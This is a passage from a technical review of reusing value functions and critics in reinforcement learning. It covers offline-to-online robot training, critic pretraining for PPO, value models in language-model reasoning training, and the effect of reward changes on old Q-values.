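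Dong and colleagues tried three ways to get closer to the final Q-function by improving the policy during offline training instead of just evaluating it. They trained EXPO's adjusting policy offline, trained a separate policy to raise the Q-value while staying close to the demonstrations, and shifted the main policy's actions directly towards higher Q-values. None of these improved the final success rate or the preference accuracy. The agents could search for better actions only by using the Q-function, and the recordings couldn't correct its errors about actions they didn't contain.

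The researchers' remedy, initialization via policy ensemble (IPE), is to collect more varied data. They train several additional policies on the same demonstrations, for example with different random seeds or subsets of the demonstrations. Each policy plays some episodes, and the new agent starts online training with these episodes in its memory. The policies imitate the same behavior but differ in their details, so the critic trains on several actions in similar states. On average, IPE's fine-tuning performance was 1.26 times that of ordinary Q-function pretraining, and it also outperformed a random Q-function. With the same number of episodes, more policies generally worked better, and five additional policies worked best.

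IPE lets the new agent learn a Q-function from fresh environment data, which takes extra robot time to collect. It doesn't make the old estimate useful. The results also come from only three runs per setting.

### Keeping the actor and replacing the critic

*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, reports more support for discarding the old critic. The group tested four algorithms on each of 25 tasks from the same benchmark as the cube and puzzle tasks, and on each of the three other tasks. The conventional method trained an actor and a critic on the recordings for a million updates. The alternative trained only an imitating actor, then added a fresh critic and trained both on the recordings for a short warm-up, usually 10,000 updates, which took about 30 seconds on one GPU.

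After a million online steps, agents with a fresh critic usually did as well as or better than agents with an inherited one. On one task with three cubes, one algorithm reached a success rate of 98.4% with a fresh critic and 30.8% with an inherited one. But on a task with four cubes, another algorithm did better with the inherited critic, reaching 89.6% compared with 71.6% for the fresh one. On the block, can and peg tasks, neither choice was consistently better.

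The conventional agents often started out much better. On one drawer-and-window task, they succeeded every time before any online training, while the alternative agents succeeded in 16.4% of attempts. Both ended at 100%. The inherited critic therefore looks better when judged by initial performance than by final performance.

The two runs in this comparison differ in their actors as well as their critics. The conventional actor had learned from its critic during the million offline updates, while the alternative actor had learned mostly by imitation. The fresh critic had also had some training on the same recordings. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that long critic training on old recordings can be unnecessary than that the recordings contain nothing useful for a critic.

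Long training can also do harm. In one test by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the actor only imitated recorded actions during the warm-up, while the critic learned to evaluate it. The longer the warm-up, the lower the critic's average value estimate became and the worse the agent did online. They attribute the fall to the actor copying poor actions from the recordings, since the critic's training targets were based on those actions. When the actor also learned from the critic, the length of the warm-up mattered little.

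They also built a 16-state task in which the recorded policy headed for a penalty of 8 and the new policy headed for a reward of 12. When an inherited critic and a fresh one received the same 500 online updates, the fresh critic had the smaller error throughout. The two policies differ so much that this is close to the worst case for inheriting a critic.

### Values on the wrong scale

Many offline algorithms make their Q-functions too low on purpose. If the Q-function overrates an action that is missing from the recordings, the agent can't try the action and find out. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) protects against this by adding a penalty to the Bellman error:

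α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions)

Training minimizes the penalty, weighted by α, which lowers the values of actions the policy would choose and raises the values of actions in the recordings. The resulting policy stays close to what the recordings support, but the values can end up far below the returns the policy earns.

In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) explain why CQL's low estimates cause trouble once the agent goes online. Suppose a robot has learned a grip that earns 10 on average, but CQL estimates its value at 2. A clumsy grip earns 5, and CQL estimates its value at 1. The estimates rank the two grips correctly. Then the robot tries the clumsy grip, receives 5, and raises that grip's estimate towards 5. Once the estimate passes 2, the policy switches to the clumsy grip. Performance recovers only after the robot has tried the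 good grip often enough to correct that estimate too.

The error in the old values is harmless as long as it affects both grips, but it causes trouble when experience corrects the value of only one grip. Starting values that are too high are easier to correct, as Abel and colleagues argued for MaxQInit.

Nakamoto and colleagues therefore require the old values to be calibrated. They choose a reference policy μ, usually the one that produced the recordings, and ask that in every recorded state

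average of Q(s,a) over the new policy's actions ≥ V_μ(s)

If the reference policy earns 6 with its grips, a calibrated estimate for the good grip is at least 6, so the clumsy grip, at 5, can no longer rank above it. A third grip that earns 7 still could, but performance would then fall from 10 to 7 rather than to 5. The estimate can still be wrong after calibration, but the policy is kept from switching to actions worse than the reference.

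Calibrated Q-learning, or Cal-QL, does this by changing one line of CQL. In the part of the penalty that pushes values down, it replaces Q(s,a) with the larger of Q(s,a) and V_μ(s). Once Q falls below V_μ, lowering it further no longer reduces the penalty, so the downward push stops. The reference values can come directly from the returns in the recordings. On a set of simulated kitchen tasks, values from a network trained to predict those returns worked about as well.

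The researchers compared the method with others on 11 tasks in which robots walk through mazes, operate a kitchen, or handle objects. The table gives averages on a scale from 0 to 100. Regret is the average shortfall during online training, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Method | Score before online training | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
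| Implicit Q-learning | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL, then an algorithm without pessimism | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |

Cal-QL and CQL began at about the same level on average, so a better initial policy doesn't explain most of the difference. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, CQL fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. But Cal-QL also uses its modified penalty during online training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the starting values.

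How much calibration matters depends on the recordings. In one maze, Nakamoto and colleagues used recordings of a scripted controller that always took the robot from the same start to the same goal. CQL's values were far too low, and its performance dropped during online training and never recovered, while Cal-QL's didn't drop. With recordings from all over the maze, the two methods did equally well, because CQL's values were already above the reference almost everywhere.

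### The drop at the start of online training

Cal-QL still mixes the old recordings into its online training. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained online without them. On one kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and implicit Q-learning fell to near 0% and didn't recover. Cal-QL's success rate also fell, but returned to about its earlier level.

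This time the values fell before they recovered. Suppose a familiar action has an accurate value of 0.8, and online it leads to a state slightly different from any in the recordings. The pessimistic Q-function gives that state a value of 0.1. With a discount of 0.99 and no immediate reward, the training target for the familiar action is 0.099, so its value falls. The action before it then bootstraps from the lower value, and the error moves backwards through the episode, a process Zhou and colleagues call a downward spiral. Earlier, training on the recordings counteracted this because it kept the familiar values from falling.

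Warm-Start RL (WSRL) copies the old policy and Q-function but has the frozen old policy act for the first 5,000 online steps. The agent then trains on the new data with an ordinary algorithm without a pessimistic penalty. The warm-up provides experience similar to the recordings, where the old values are less pessimistic, and the values no longer collapse. On seven tasks, WSRL learned much faster than the other methods that also trained without the recordings. Collecting the warm-up data with random actions instead gave almost no benefit.

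WSRL's performance still dropped after the warm-up, but it recovered much faster than CQL's or Cal-QL's. The researchers tried to prevent the drop by freezing the policy for another 10,000 or 30,000 steps while the Q-function adapted, but the policy still got worse as soon as it resumed learning. They suggest that some loss may be unavoidable when a small change in an action can turn success into failure.

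They also tested the two inherited parts separately. Copying the policy was important for fast learning in the kitchen tasks. Copying the Q-function sped up learning in the mazes, where the recordings covered many places and routes, but added nothing in some other domains. The narrower recordings in the kitchen and robot-hand tasks probably produced less informative Q-functions.

On a real robot arm, WSRL raised the success rate at inserting a block with pegs from 13 out of 20 to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. A method that learned from scratch with the same recordings succeeded 0 out of 20 times after 50 minutes. The WSRL run started with both the old policy and the old Q-function, so we can't tell from this result how much the Q-function contributed.

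### Evidence for preparing the critic

A trained critic has clearer benefits with PPO. In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) started from expert policies on 15 simulated robot tasks. The experts had reached only 65% of the target score, which left room for improvement. The researchers trained an actor to imitate the expert, ran the actor for some episodes, and trained a critic to predict the actor's returns. They then trained both with PPO.

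Compared with pretraining the actor alone, this reduced the environment steps needed to reach the target by 30.9% on average. The totals include the steps in the demonstrations and the critic's training episodes, but not those used to train the expert.

| Task | Steps with pretrained actor only | Steps with pretrained actor and critic |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2D (two-legged walking) | 190,600 | 56,100 |
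| Hopper (one-legged hopping) | 87,000 | 30,900 |
| FetchPickAndPlace (moving an object) | 210,000 | 106,000 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 73,000 | 60,600 |
| Humanoid (walking) | 52,100 | 53,100 |

An untrained critic can also damage a good actor. On Walker2D, when only the actor was pretrained, the score fell below the expert's during the first 200,000 steps. Pretraining the critic reduced such drops on some tasks.

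On three of the 15 tasks, pretraining the critic increased the total number of steps, by at most 9.2%. PPO itself took the same number of steps with or without the pretrained critic, so the critic neither helped nor hurt PPO on these tasks. The entire increase came from the extra episodes used to train the critic.

The 30.9% may overstate the critic's effect. Kernbach and colleagues tuned the number of critic-training episodes for each task, and the totals exclude the steps used for tuning. They also used a network design that keeps part of the pretrained actor frozen. When both the actor and critic were pretrained, this design alone saved 22.1% of the steps. It is unclear from the paper whether the agents with only a pretrained actor had the same design.

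Kernbach and colleagues also corrected a scale error. Many simulators cut off an episode after a fixed number of steps, even if the robot is still walking. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount of 0.99, walking forever would return 100, but the recorded return ten steps before the cut-off is only 9.6. A critic trained on such returns underestimates the value of the last states of every episode. The researchers let the training episodes run longer, until the missing rewards were negligible. In this example, 459 extra steps keep the error below 1. The change saved 10.4% of the environment steps.

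In an earlier test, an untrained critic made a trained actor forget its skill. Uchendu and colleagues repeated the test, but first trained the critic on 100,000 steps of the old policy's play. They describe this version as a stronger baseline.

Their other experiments are less favorable to copying. In some runs of jump-start RL, the new agent started with copies of the old networks, and in others it started with new ones. With 100,000 recorded steps from a medium-sized maze, agents with copied networks scored 22 and those with new networks scored 87. With a million recorded steps from a large maze, the copied networks did better, 72 to 63. Across all their tasks, new networks usually worked better when the recordings were poor, and copied ones seemed to work better when the recordings were dense and high-quality. These runs copied the actor and critic together, so either could be responsible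 for the differences.

### Which differences explain the conflict?

| Study | Algorithm | Old recordings during online training | Pretraining of the critic | Effect of the pretrained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Off-policy | Kept | Bootstrapping on recordings | Little or none, sometimes harmful |
| Zhou and colleagues | Off-policy | Discarded | Pessimistic bootstrapping on recordings | Faster learning in mazes, nothing in some other domains |
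| Kernbach and colleagues | On-policy (PPO) | Discarded | Predicting the new actor's returns | 30.9% fewer steps |

Access to the recordings is probably one reason for the different results. A Q-function trained on recordings summarizes them, so an off-policy agent that still has the recordings can rebuild it with some extra computing and no extra environment steps. PPO doesn't reuse old data, so a critic is the only way to pass on what earlier episodes revealed about returns. This explanation also fits Rahman and Xue's results, in which PPO gained from an old Q-network on an unchanged task.

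The algorithms also need different things from a critic. PPO needs only the value of each state under the current policy. An off-policy agent that picks actions by their Q-values needs a critic that ranks actions correctly, including actions the old policy never took. A Q-function that gives every action in a state the same value can't do this, but it could still be a good critic for PPO.

Dong and colleagues expect the mismatch between old and new Q-functions to affect on-policy algorithms too, but they didn't test any. The mismatch should be smallest in an experiment like that of Kernbach and colleagues, because they discarded the expert's critic and used a critic that estimated values for the new actor exactly as it was when PPO began. Their result therefore supports training a critic for the new agent before the actor starts to learn, but gives little direct support for reusing an old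 agent's critic.

Seen this way, the studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Li, Zhang and colleagues also trained their fresh critic before the agent went online, although the actor was already learning from it during the warm-up. Kernbach and colleagues compared their method with one that trains a fresh critic online while the actor stays frozen. On seven of the 15 tasks, the comparison method took fewer steps than training both networks from the start.

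The harm from a random critic depends partly on how much the critic can change the actor. In EXPO, the critic never alters the main policy, and the second policy can make only small adjustments. In Uchendu and colleagues' test, the actor followed the untrained critic. Something else must matter too, because RLPD's actor has no such protection and did just as well with a random Q-function. RLPD made 20 updates per step on data that included the recordings, so its critic had a chance to improve before the actor had played for long.

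The choice of tasks explains less. In six of Kernbach and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm reached for a target or moved objects, broadly as in Dong and colleagues' tasks, and the pretrained critic saved 17% to 70% of the steps.

The quality of the recordings may matter more than the type of task. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, proposed comparing the pretrained policy's average return with the average return in the recordings. If the policy is better, they recommend a method that preserves the pretrained agent. If the recordings are better, they recommend one that relies on the recordings and may even reset the networks. They tested this rule on 63 combinations of task, recordings and pretraining algorithm, with ten runs of each. It predicted the result correctly in 45 cases and predicted the opposite in three. In the other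 15, either the comparison or the result was a tie.

The rule worked best when either the agent's policy or the recordings were clearly better. Methods that preserved the agent won in 24 of the 32 cases where its policy was better, and methods that relied on the recordings won in 19 of the 23 cases where the recordings were better. When the two were about equal, the rule was right in only two of eight cases. The rule also treats the pretrained agent's policy and critic as a unit, so an engineer who has decided to keep the policy still has to find out whether the critic is worth keeping.

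## How are value estimates reused in training language models?

Kernbach and colleagues' robots learned faster when the critic had some training before the actor began to learn. Researchers using PPO on language models adopted the same practice after models trained with a badly initialized critic stopped reasoning and began to guess.

### Text as a reinforcement-learning task

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The dynamics are trivial because the model adds each new token to the end of the text. The reward usually comes only when the answer is complete. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and −1 if they don't.

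Researchers usually set the discount factor γ to 1, so the value of an unfinished answer is the expected final reward. For example, if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the model answers correctly 70% of the time from some point, the value there is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The critic is typically a second copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single number.

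### Why a reward model makes a poor critic

PPO became common for language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots to give answers that people prefer. No program can check whether people will prefer an answer, so engineers first train a reward model, a network that scores complete answers the way human judges would. A reward model already takes in text and outputs a number, and engineers commonly copied its weights into the critic at the start of PPO.

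Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) show in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* why initializing a critic from a reward model fails when a language model writes out long reasoning before it answers. The reward model learns to score text only at the marker that ends an answer, so it tends to give unfinished text low scores, with the lowest near the beginning. A critic should output the expected final reward, which can be as high for a half-written solution as for a complete one.

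The scores rise as the text grows, and GAE counts each rise as evidence that the latest token was a good choice. These errors add up along the answer, so the earliest tokens had the most inflated advantages in Yuan and colleagues' runs. The answers soon became much shorter and less accurate. The program that checked the answers gave no extra reward for short ones, so the change must have come from the advantages.

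Yuan and colleagues don't explain in detail why favoring early tokens shortens the answers. A likely reason is that when a critic's estimates are too low, ending an episode looks better than it is. This is the opposite of the bias that would discourage a spacecraft from landing.

Suppose a model earns +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and its 1,000-token answers are correct half the time, so the true value is about 0 throughout. The critic, copied from the reward model, starts with an estimate of −1 that rises by 0.001 per token. With λ = 0.95, an ordinary token early in the answer has an average advantage of +0.02 instead of 0. If the model stops after 100 tokens and guesses, it is right 20% of the time, for an average reward of −0.6. The critic's estimate at that point is −0.9, so stopping has an average advantage of +0.3. PPO then makes early guesses more likely, although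 they lower the expected reward by 0.6.

### Pretraining the critic and saving it

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is value pretraining. Before reinforcement learning starts, they generate answers with the initial policy, which they keep fixed, and train the critic to predict the complete return. The targets are observed rewards, so the critic's own errors don't affect them.

They continue until two measures settle. The value loss is the critic's average squared error, and the explained variance is

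1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

where R is the observed return and V the critic's estimate. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a critic no better than a constant guess, and negative for a worse one. (The paper asks for both measures to become low, but a good critic has a high explained variance.) The loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast stage as adjustment to the range of the rewards and the slow stage as learning which tokens help.

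They then save the critic, and later experiments load it. This reuses a value estimate directly, under favorable conditions. The runs start from the same policy that the critic learned to evaluate, and the task and reward stay the same. Each run also keeps training its own copy of the critic, so it needs no separate rule for phasing out the old estimates. A run that started from a different model would face the policy mismatch that made old Q-functions unhelpful to robots.

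Pretraining the critic for longer did not always improve results. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, models whose critics had 50, 100 and 150 steps of pretraining scored 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting at 150 steps. But scores on science questions and programming hardly differed between 100 and 150 steps, so the drop on the AIME may be noise.

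### How much does value pretraining contribute?

Yuan and colleagues' full method, VC-PPO, also uses a different λ for each network. The critic learns with λ = 1 because, with λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of only 0.6%, and these answers are thousands of tokens long. The actor keeps λ = 0.95. Yuan and colleagues argue that an arbitrary critic adds no bias to the actor's updates, but this is true only if the actor's λ is also 1.

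The model had 32 billion parameters, and its context was limited to about 8,000 tokens. Plain PPO scored 5.6% on the AIME, value pretraining without the separate λ scored 29.4%, and the full method scored 41.9%. The middle run probably differed from plain PPO in its λ as well, since three of its four reported scores are identical to those of a run with λ = 1 for both networks. Its 24-point gain over plain PPO may therefore not come from value pretraining alone. The paper doesn't report a run with the separate λ but without value pretraining.

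Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report a more complete test in *VAPO*, a later paper from the same company, ByteDance. They combined both changes with five others, then removed one at a time. For value pretraining, they trained the critic for 50 steps before the policy began to learn.

| Change removed | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Value pretraining | 11 |
| Separate λ for the critic | 33 |
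| λ adjusted to the length of the answer | 45 |
| Higher upper limit for clipping | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the loss | 53 |
| Extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Several answers per prompt | 55 |

Plain PPO scored 5. The losses from removing each of the seven changes add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain of 55, so the changes' effects can't be independent. Without value pretraining, the answers collapsed as they did in plain PPO, and the other six changes together raised the score by only 6 points. Those six helped mainly once the critic no longer destroyed the model's reasoning.

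In both papers, the critics without pretraining started from a reward model, so the experiments compare a good value estimate with a misleading one. Neither paper measures how much pretraining gains over a critic whose initial estimates are uninformative rather than misleading.

### Doing without a critic

Many researchers avoid the problem by having no critic at all. In group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and their average reward serves as the baseline:

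A = (R − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is −0.5, and the advantages are about +1.62 for the correct answers and −0.54 for the incorrect ones.

According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), critic-free methods are the practical default because a full-sized critic takes a lot of memory and a language model is easy to sample. A language model can attempt the same prompt any number of times, whereas a robot can't easily return to exactly the same state. The average reward from a group of attempts also reflects the current policy, so it never goes out of date and needs no pretraining.

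*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes three drawbacks of scoring each answer against its group's average reward. A correct step in a failed answer gets the same negative advantage as the mistake that made it fail. Training must wait for the slowest answer in each group. Small groups also give noisy baselines. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of 50%, the typical error of the average is 0.19 for a group of eight and 0.13 for a group of 16.

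The waiting wastes the most time for agents that use tools, because some attempts take far longer than others. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore reintroduced the critic in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SAO, takes one attempt per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is finished. They consider large-scale value pretraining essential, because a single attempt gives no group average to compare against. They used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

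Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, tested SAO without the pretrained critic, which is not public. Their critic started as a copy of the policy, so it had not yet learned to estimate value, but it also had no bias from a reward model. After ten warm-up steps, its explained variance was still about −3 on mathematics and −5 on mathematics with a programming tool. It rose to zero within about 40 steps. At step 100, the model was 9.9 points behind GRPO on mathematics and 6 points behind with the tool. By step 500, it had nearly caught up without the tool and moved ahead with it.

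Bai and colleagues attribute the slow start to the untrained critic. This explanation fits the tool-use runs, which were behind from the beginning. On mathematics, the gap in training accuracy opened only after about step 50, when the explained variance was already positive, so something else must have contributed.

| Study | Pretrained critic | Test | Critic's lead over group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
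| Yuan and colleagues | Yes | AIME, with a context of 16,000 tokens | 9.9 points |
| Hou and colleagues | Yes | AIME 2025, with a programming tool | 3.8 points |
| Hou and colleagues | Yes | Repairing software | 2.8 points |
| Bai and colleagues | No | AIME 2024–2026 | −1.7 points |
| Bai and colleagues | No | AIME 2024–2026, with a programming tool | 1.4 points |

The models and training recipes differ too much for the table to measure the benefit of pretraining. It suggests, though, that starting with an untrained critic slows training, and that starting with one copied from a reward model can make the run fail.

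A run can also use group averages until its critic is ready. Bai and colleagues switch once, when the critic's predictions are accurate enough. Venkatraman and colleagues shift gradually with a method called TETHER, whose baseline is

b = (1 − ρ) × average reward of the other answers + ρV

The weight ρ starts at 0. After each batch, the program finds the value of ρ that would have best predicted the rewards, and moves ρ towards it for the next batch. The agent therefore relies more on the value estimate as the estimate improves, which is the opposite of weaning. On four tasks with 4-billion-parameter models, TETHER always beat the critic alone. It beat the group average on two tasks, matched it on one, and did worse on the fourth, Sudoku.

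### Preparing a critic for a better policy

A critic pretrained on the starting model becomes outdated as the model improves, partly because long answers become more likely to be correct. In *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), only 5% of the starting model's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 training steps. A critic trained only on the starting model's answers could learn to treat great length as a sign of failure, and would then assign low values to the long reasoning that later succeeds.

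Shen and colleagues therefore pretrained a critic on answers from several policies of different strengths. Early in the run, this critic predicted rewards better than one pretrained on answers from the starting model alone, and the policy trained with it reached a higher final score in the same number of updates. The other critic gradually caught up in accuracy. The two critics also had different amounts of pretraining data, so variety may not explain the whole difference. Dong and colleagues' robots benefited from similar variety, but the new agent received the data itself rather than a critic trained on it.

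With a 35-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 80.5% over seven benchmarks, against 76.4% for a modern version of GRPO. Part of the lead came from using the critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty, since the method scored 79.0% with randomly chosen prompts. With a 397-billion-parameter model and without this selection, it scored 87.3%, against 85.1% for GRPO. These comparisons are based on training steps, not time, and each step took 27% to 40% longer with the critic.

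### One value model for many policies

To make a value model work for policies it wasn't trained on, several researchers give it a description of the policy as an extra input. An ordinary critic can't reliably estimate values for other policies because its weights encode the success rates of only one.

In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a value model a sample of the policy's answers to other questions to describe that policy. They trained the value model on scored answers from many chatbots, froze it, and used its estimates as PPO's advantages. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way scored 39.2, compared with 36.3 for standard PPO, 34.1 for GRPO and 20.6 before training. Not having to train a critic cut memory use by 30% to 40% and training time by 30% to 45%.

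The frozen model replaces both the reward and the critic, so nothing in the run can correct its errors. Huang, Wang and colleagues argue that this loses no information, since a reward model and a value model can learn from the same human judgments. But their proof assumes that the frozen estimates stay accurate for the current policy, which is the main point in doubt. They acknowledge that a fixed critic may fail when the policy changes a lot.

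In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) train a value model to predict how likely a policy is to solve a new prompt, given a list of 256 of the policy's past results. Each result records a prompt and whether the policy solved it. When the policy improves, the list changes but the value model's weights stay the same. They trained the value model on about 247 saved versions of each of three language models.

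A value model's score is how often it rated a prompt that the policy could solve above one that it couldn't, where guessing gives 0.5. On prompts absent from all earlier training, V0 scored between 0.69 and 0.71 for the three models, while an ordinary value model, retrained at every step, scored between 0.51 and 0.56. The ordinary model had scored between 0.83 and 0.90 when prompts could recur, so it had mostly memorized which prompts were hard. V0's accuracy also held up on later versions of a policy, on a stronger type of model, and on other subjects.

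V0 estimates a value only for the prompt, before the model writes anything, so it can replace the group average but can't be used to distinguish good reasoning steps from bad ones. Zhang, Yao and colleagues used it to decide how many answers to generate for each prompt and which of several models should handle a request.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, used a version of V0 trained on data from more language models as a baseline in reinforcement learning. They mix its frozen estimate V with the average reward m of k answers:

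b = wm + (1 − w)V, with w = Δ² / (Δ² + 1/k) and Δ² = max(0, (m − V)² − 1/k)

With rewards of 1 and −1, chance alone gives the average reward m a variance of at most 1/k. If V and m differ by no more than this variance would explain, w is 0 and the baseline is V. Suppose V is 0.2 and the model writes four answers. If three are correct, m is 0.5 and the baseline stays at 0.2. If all four are wrong, w rises to 0.83 and the baseline falls to −0.79. In the full method, the program also generates more answers, up to 16, when V and m differ greatly.

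Even without the extra answers, groups of four or eight with this baseline outperformed GRPO with groups of 16 on mathematics, at the same total number of answers per step. With one or two answers per prompt, training failed to converge because unlucky results often exceeded the allowed difference, which made the program discard accurate estimates. Only the GRPO runs had a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the baseline may not account for the entire gain.

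This is the clearest case of a value estimate from old language-model runs speeding up a new one. The test was fairly easy, though, because its policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, was one of the models whose earlier training runs had supplied the value model's data. Pretraining the value model took 128 GPUs for about 40 hours, whereas the reinforcement learning ran on 32 GPUs. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest spreading the pretraining compute over many runs by reusing one value function, but they haven't tested how many runs it could serve or how different the policy could be.

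## What happens when the new task has a different reward?

The value models reused in language-model training were used with new policies, but the reward stayed the same. When the reward changes, an old value estimate is wrong even for the policy that produced it. Its maximum error depends on the discount and the size of the change, but the harm depends mostly on whether the change makes a different action look best.

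### How far apart the old and new values can be

Suppose the dynamics and the discount stay the same, and the reward for any state and action changes by at most d. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a limit on D, the largest difference between the old and new optimal Q-functions. In the Bellman equation, the two rewards differ by at most d and the two best next values by at most D, so

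D ≤ d + γD, which gives D ≤ d / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, values range from 0 to 100. Changing each reward by at most 0.1 changes each optimal Q-value by at most 10.

An agent that acts on the old Q-values can also lose return. If every Q-value is within ε of the optimal one, the action with the highest estimate can be up to 2ε worse than the best action, because the estimate may be ε too high for the first and ε too low for the second. An agent that makes this mistake at every step loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 10, this bound is 2,000, which is not useful because no policy can lose more than 100.

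Barreto and colleagues get a much smaller limit by noting that an agent taking the action with the highest old Q-value is following the old optimal policy. The change in reward moves that policy's return and the best possible return by at most d/(1 − γ) each, so the agent loses at most 2d/(1 − γ), or 20 in the example. This limit holds only if the old Q-function is exact. If the old network's own errors are as large as 1, they can raise the limit by as much as 200, which makes it useless again.

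### Why the ranking of actions matters more

Both limits allow for a reward that changes by the full d at every step. In a task that never ends, adding 0.1 to every reward raises every Q-value by exactly 10, the most the first limit allows. But the best policy stays the same, because every action gains equally.

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) provide experimental evidence in *Robust Successor Features* that value errors and bad decisions don't always occur together. They trained four models to predict Q-values for many versions of a small grid world with a good exit, a bad exit and a penalty for every step. The versions differed in the size of the penalty and in how often the agent slipped sideways. The researchers then tested the models on 620 combinations of penalty and slip rate, averaging the results over five runs.

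| What varied in training | Average error in Q | States with the optimal action |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty and slipping | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Both, but the model had no input describing the slipping | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Penalty only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Slipping only | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The model in the last row was trained with a reward that never changed. Its value estimates were the worst of the four, but its choice of actions was the second most accurate. The differences in accuracy are small compared with the spread for each model, which was 7 to 13 percentage points, and accuracy doesn't measure how much worse the wrong actions were than the right ones.

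A correct ranking of states isn't always enough, however. Cheng and colleagues conclude from their theorem that only a heuristic's ordering of states matters, but the theorem covers only adding a constant to every value. Suppose an agent that looks one step ahead can take a reward of 0.5 and stop, or move to a state worth 0.6. With γ = 0.9, moving is worth 0.54, so the agent should move. Halving all the old values preserves their order, but moving now seems to be worth only 0.27, so the agent stops.

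### A corridor with the goal at the other end

The five-state corridor can show the opposite case, where the errors are small but the ranking is completely wrong. Suppose that entering either end finishes the episode in both tasks, so the dynamics stay fixed. The old task gave a reward of 1 for entering state 5, and the new task gives it for entering state 1.

| State | Old Q: left | Old Q: right | New Q: left | New Q: right |
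|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |

The two Q-functions differ by at most 1, below the bound of 10 for γ = 0.9. But in the new task, the old policy moves away from the reward in every state and never receives it. How much this hurts a new agent depends on how it uses the old values.

**As a baseline with full returns.** If the new agent moves at random, moving left from state 3 returns 0.60 on average and moving right returns 0.15. The old Q-function, averaged over the random policy, gives a baseline of 0.81. Both returns are below this baseline, but left still returns 0.45 more than right, so the average update is correct. However, the baseline adds noise. For a parameter that sets the probability of moving left, the variance of a single update is 0.075, compared with 0.063 without a baseline and 0.027 with the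 exact value as the baseline.

PPO normally uses its value estimates for bootstrapping too. If the averaged old Q-function is the only critic, GAE estimates the advantage of left over right as 0.9λ − 0.45. At λ = 0 this is −0.45, the exact reverse of the true advantage. At PPO's usual λ of 0.95 it is 0.405, only a tenth below the true 0.45, even though the critic ranks every state backwards. The error is this small because the corridor is short and the agent often reaches an end within a few steps. In a task with distant rewards, GAE would give more weight to the old values.

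With the old V as the shaping potential, moving left from state 3 earns a shaped reward of −0.171, and moving right earns 0. An agent that has seen only these steps prefers the wrong direction. The next step corrects this, because entering the new goal from state 2 earns 0.19, while entering the old one from state 4 earns −1. The discounted total is 0 for walking left and −0.9 for walking right. This difference of 0.9 is the same as without shaping, so the old values only delay learning.

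**When the old values serve as a short-horizon target**, they replace the later rewards that would have corrected them. In this corridor, as in its mirror image, an agent using Cheng and colleagues' method prefers the wrong direction until λ reaches about 0.46. At λ = 0, the agent moves right from state 3 because the old value of state 4 is 1. It then moves back because entering state 5 earns nothing, so it moves between states 3 and 4 forever.

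Using old values to shorten the agent's horizon does the most harm when the reward changes, but it can also help the most when those values are right. Cheng and colleagues tested a shortened horizon on a simulated arm that lost a point for every step until it reached a target, using a hand-written heuristic based on the distance to the target. Agents with ordinary or shaped rewards struggled to learn the task, while those with the shortened horizon learned it much faster.

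Copying the old Q-table as starting values is risky if the agent doesn't explore. The old value of moving left in state 2 is 0, because that move used to end the episode without a reward. If the agent always takes the highest-valued action, its other moves will earn nothing, and their values will shrink towards 0 without ever reaching it. The agent will therefore never try moving left, the one move that now earns the reward. A similar problem may explain why Ramaswamy and Senanayake's greedy agent never reached the goal after they swapped it with the penalty.

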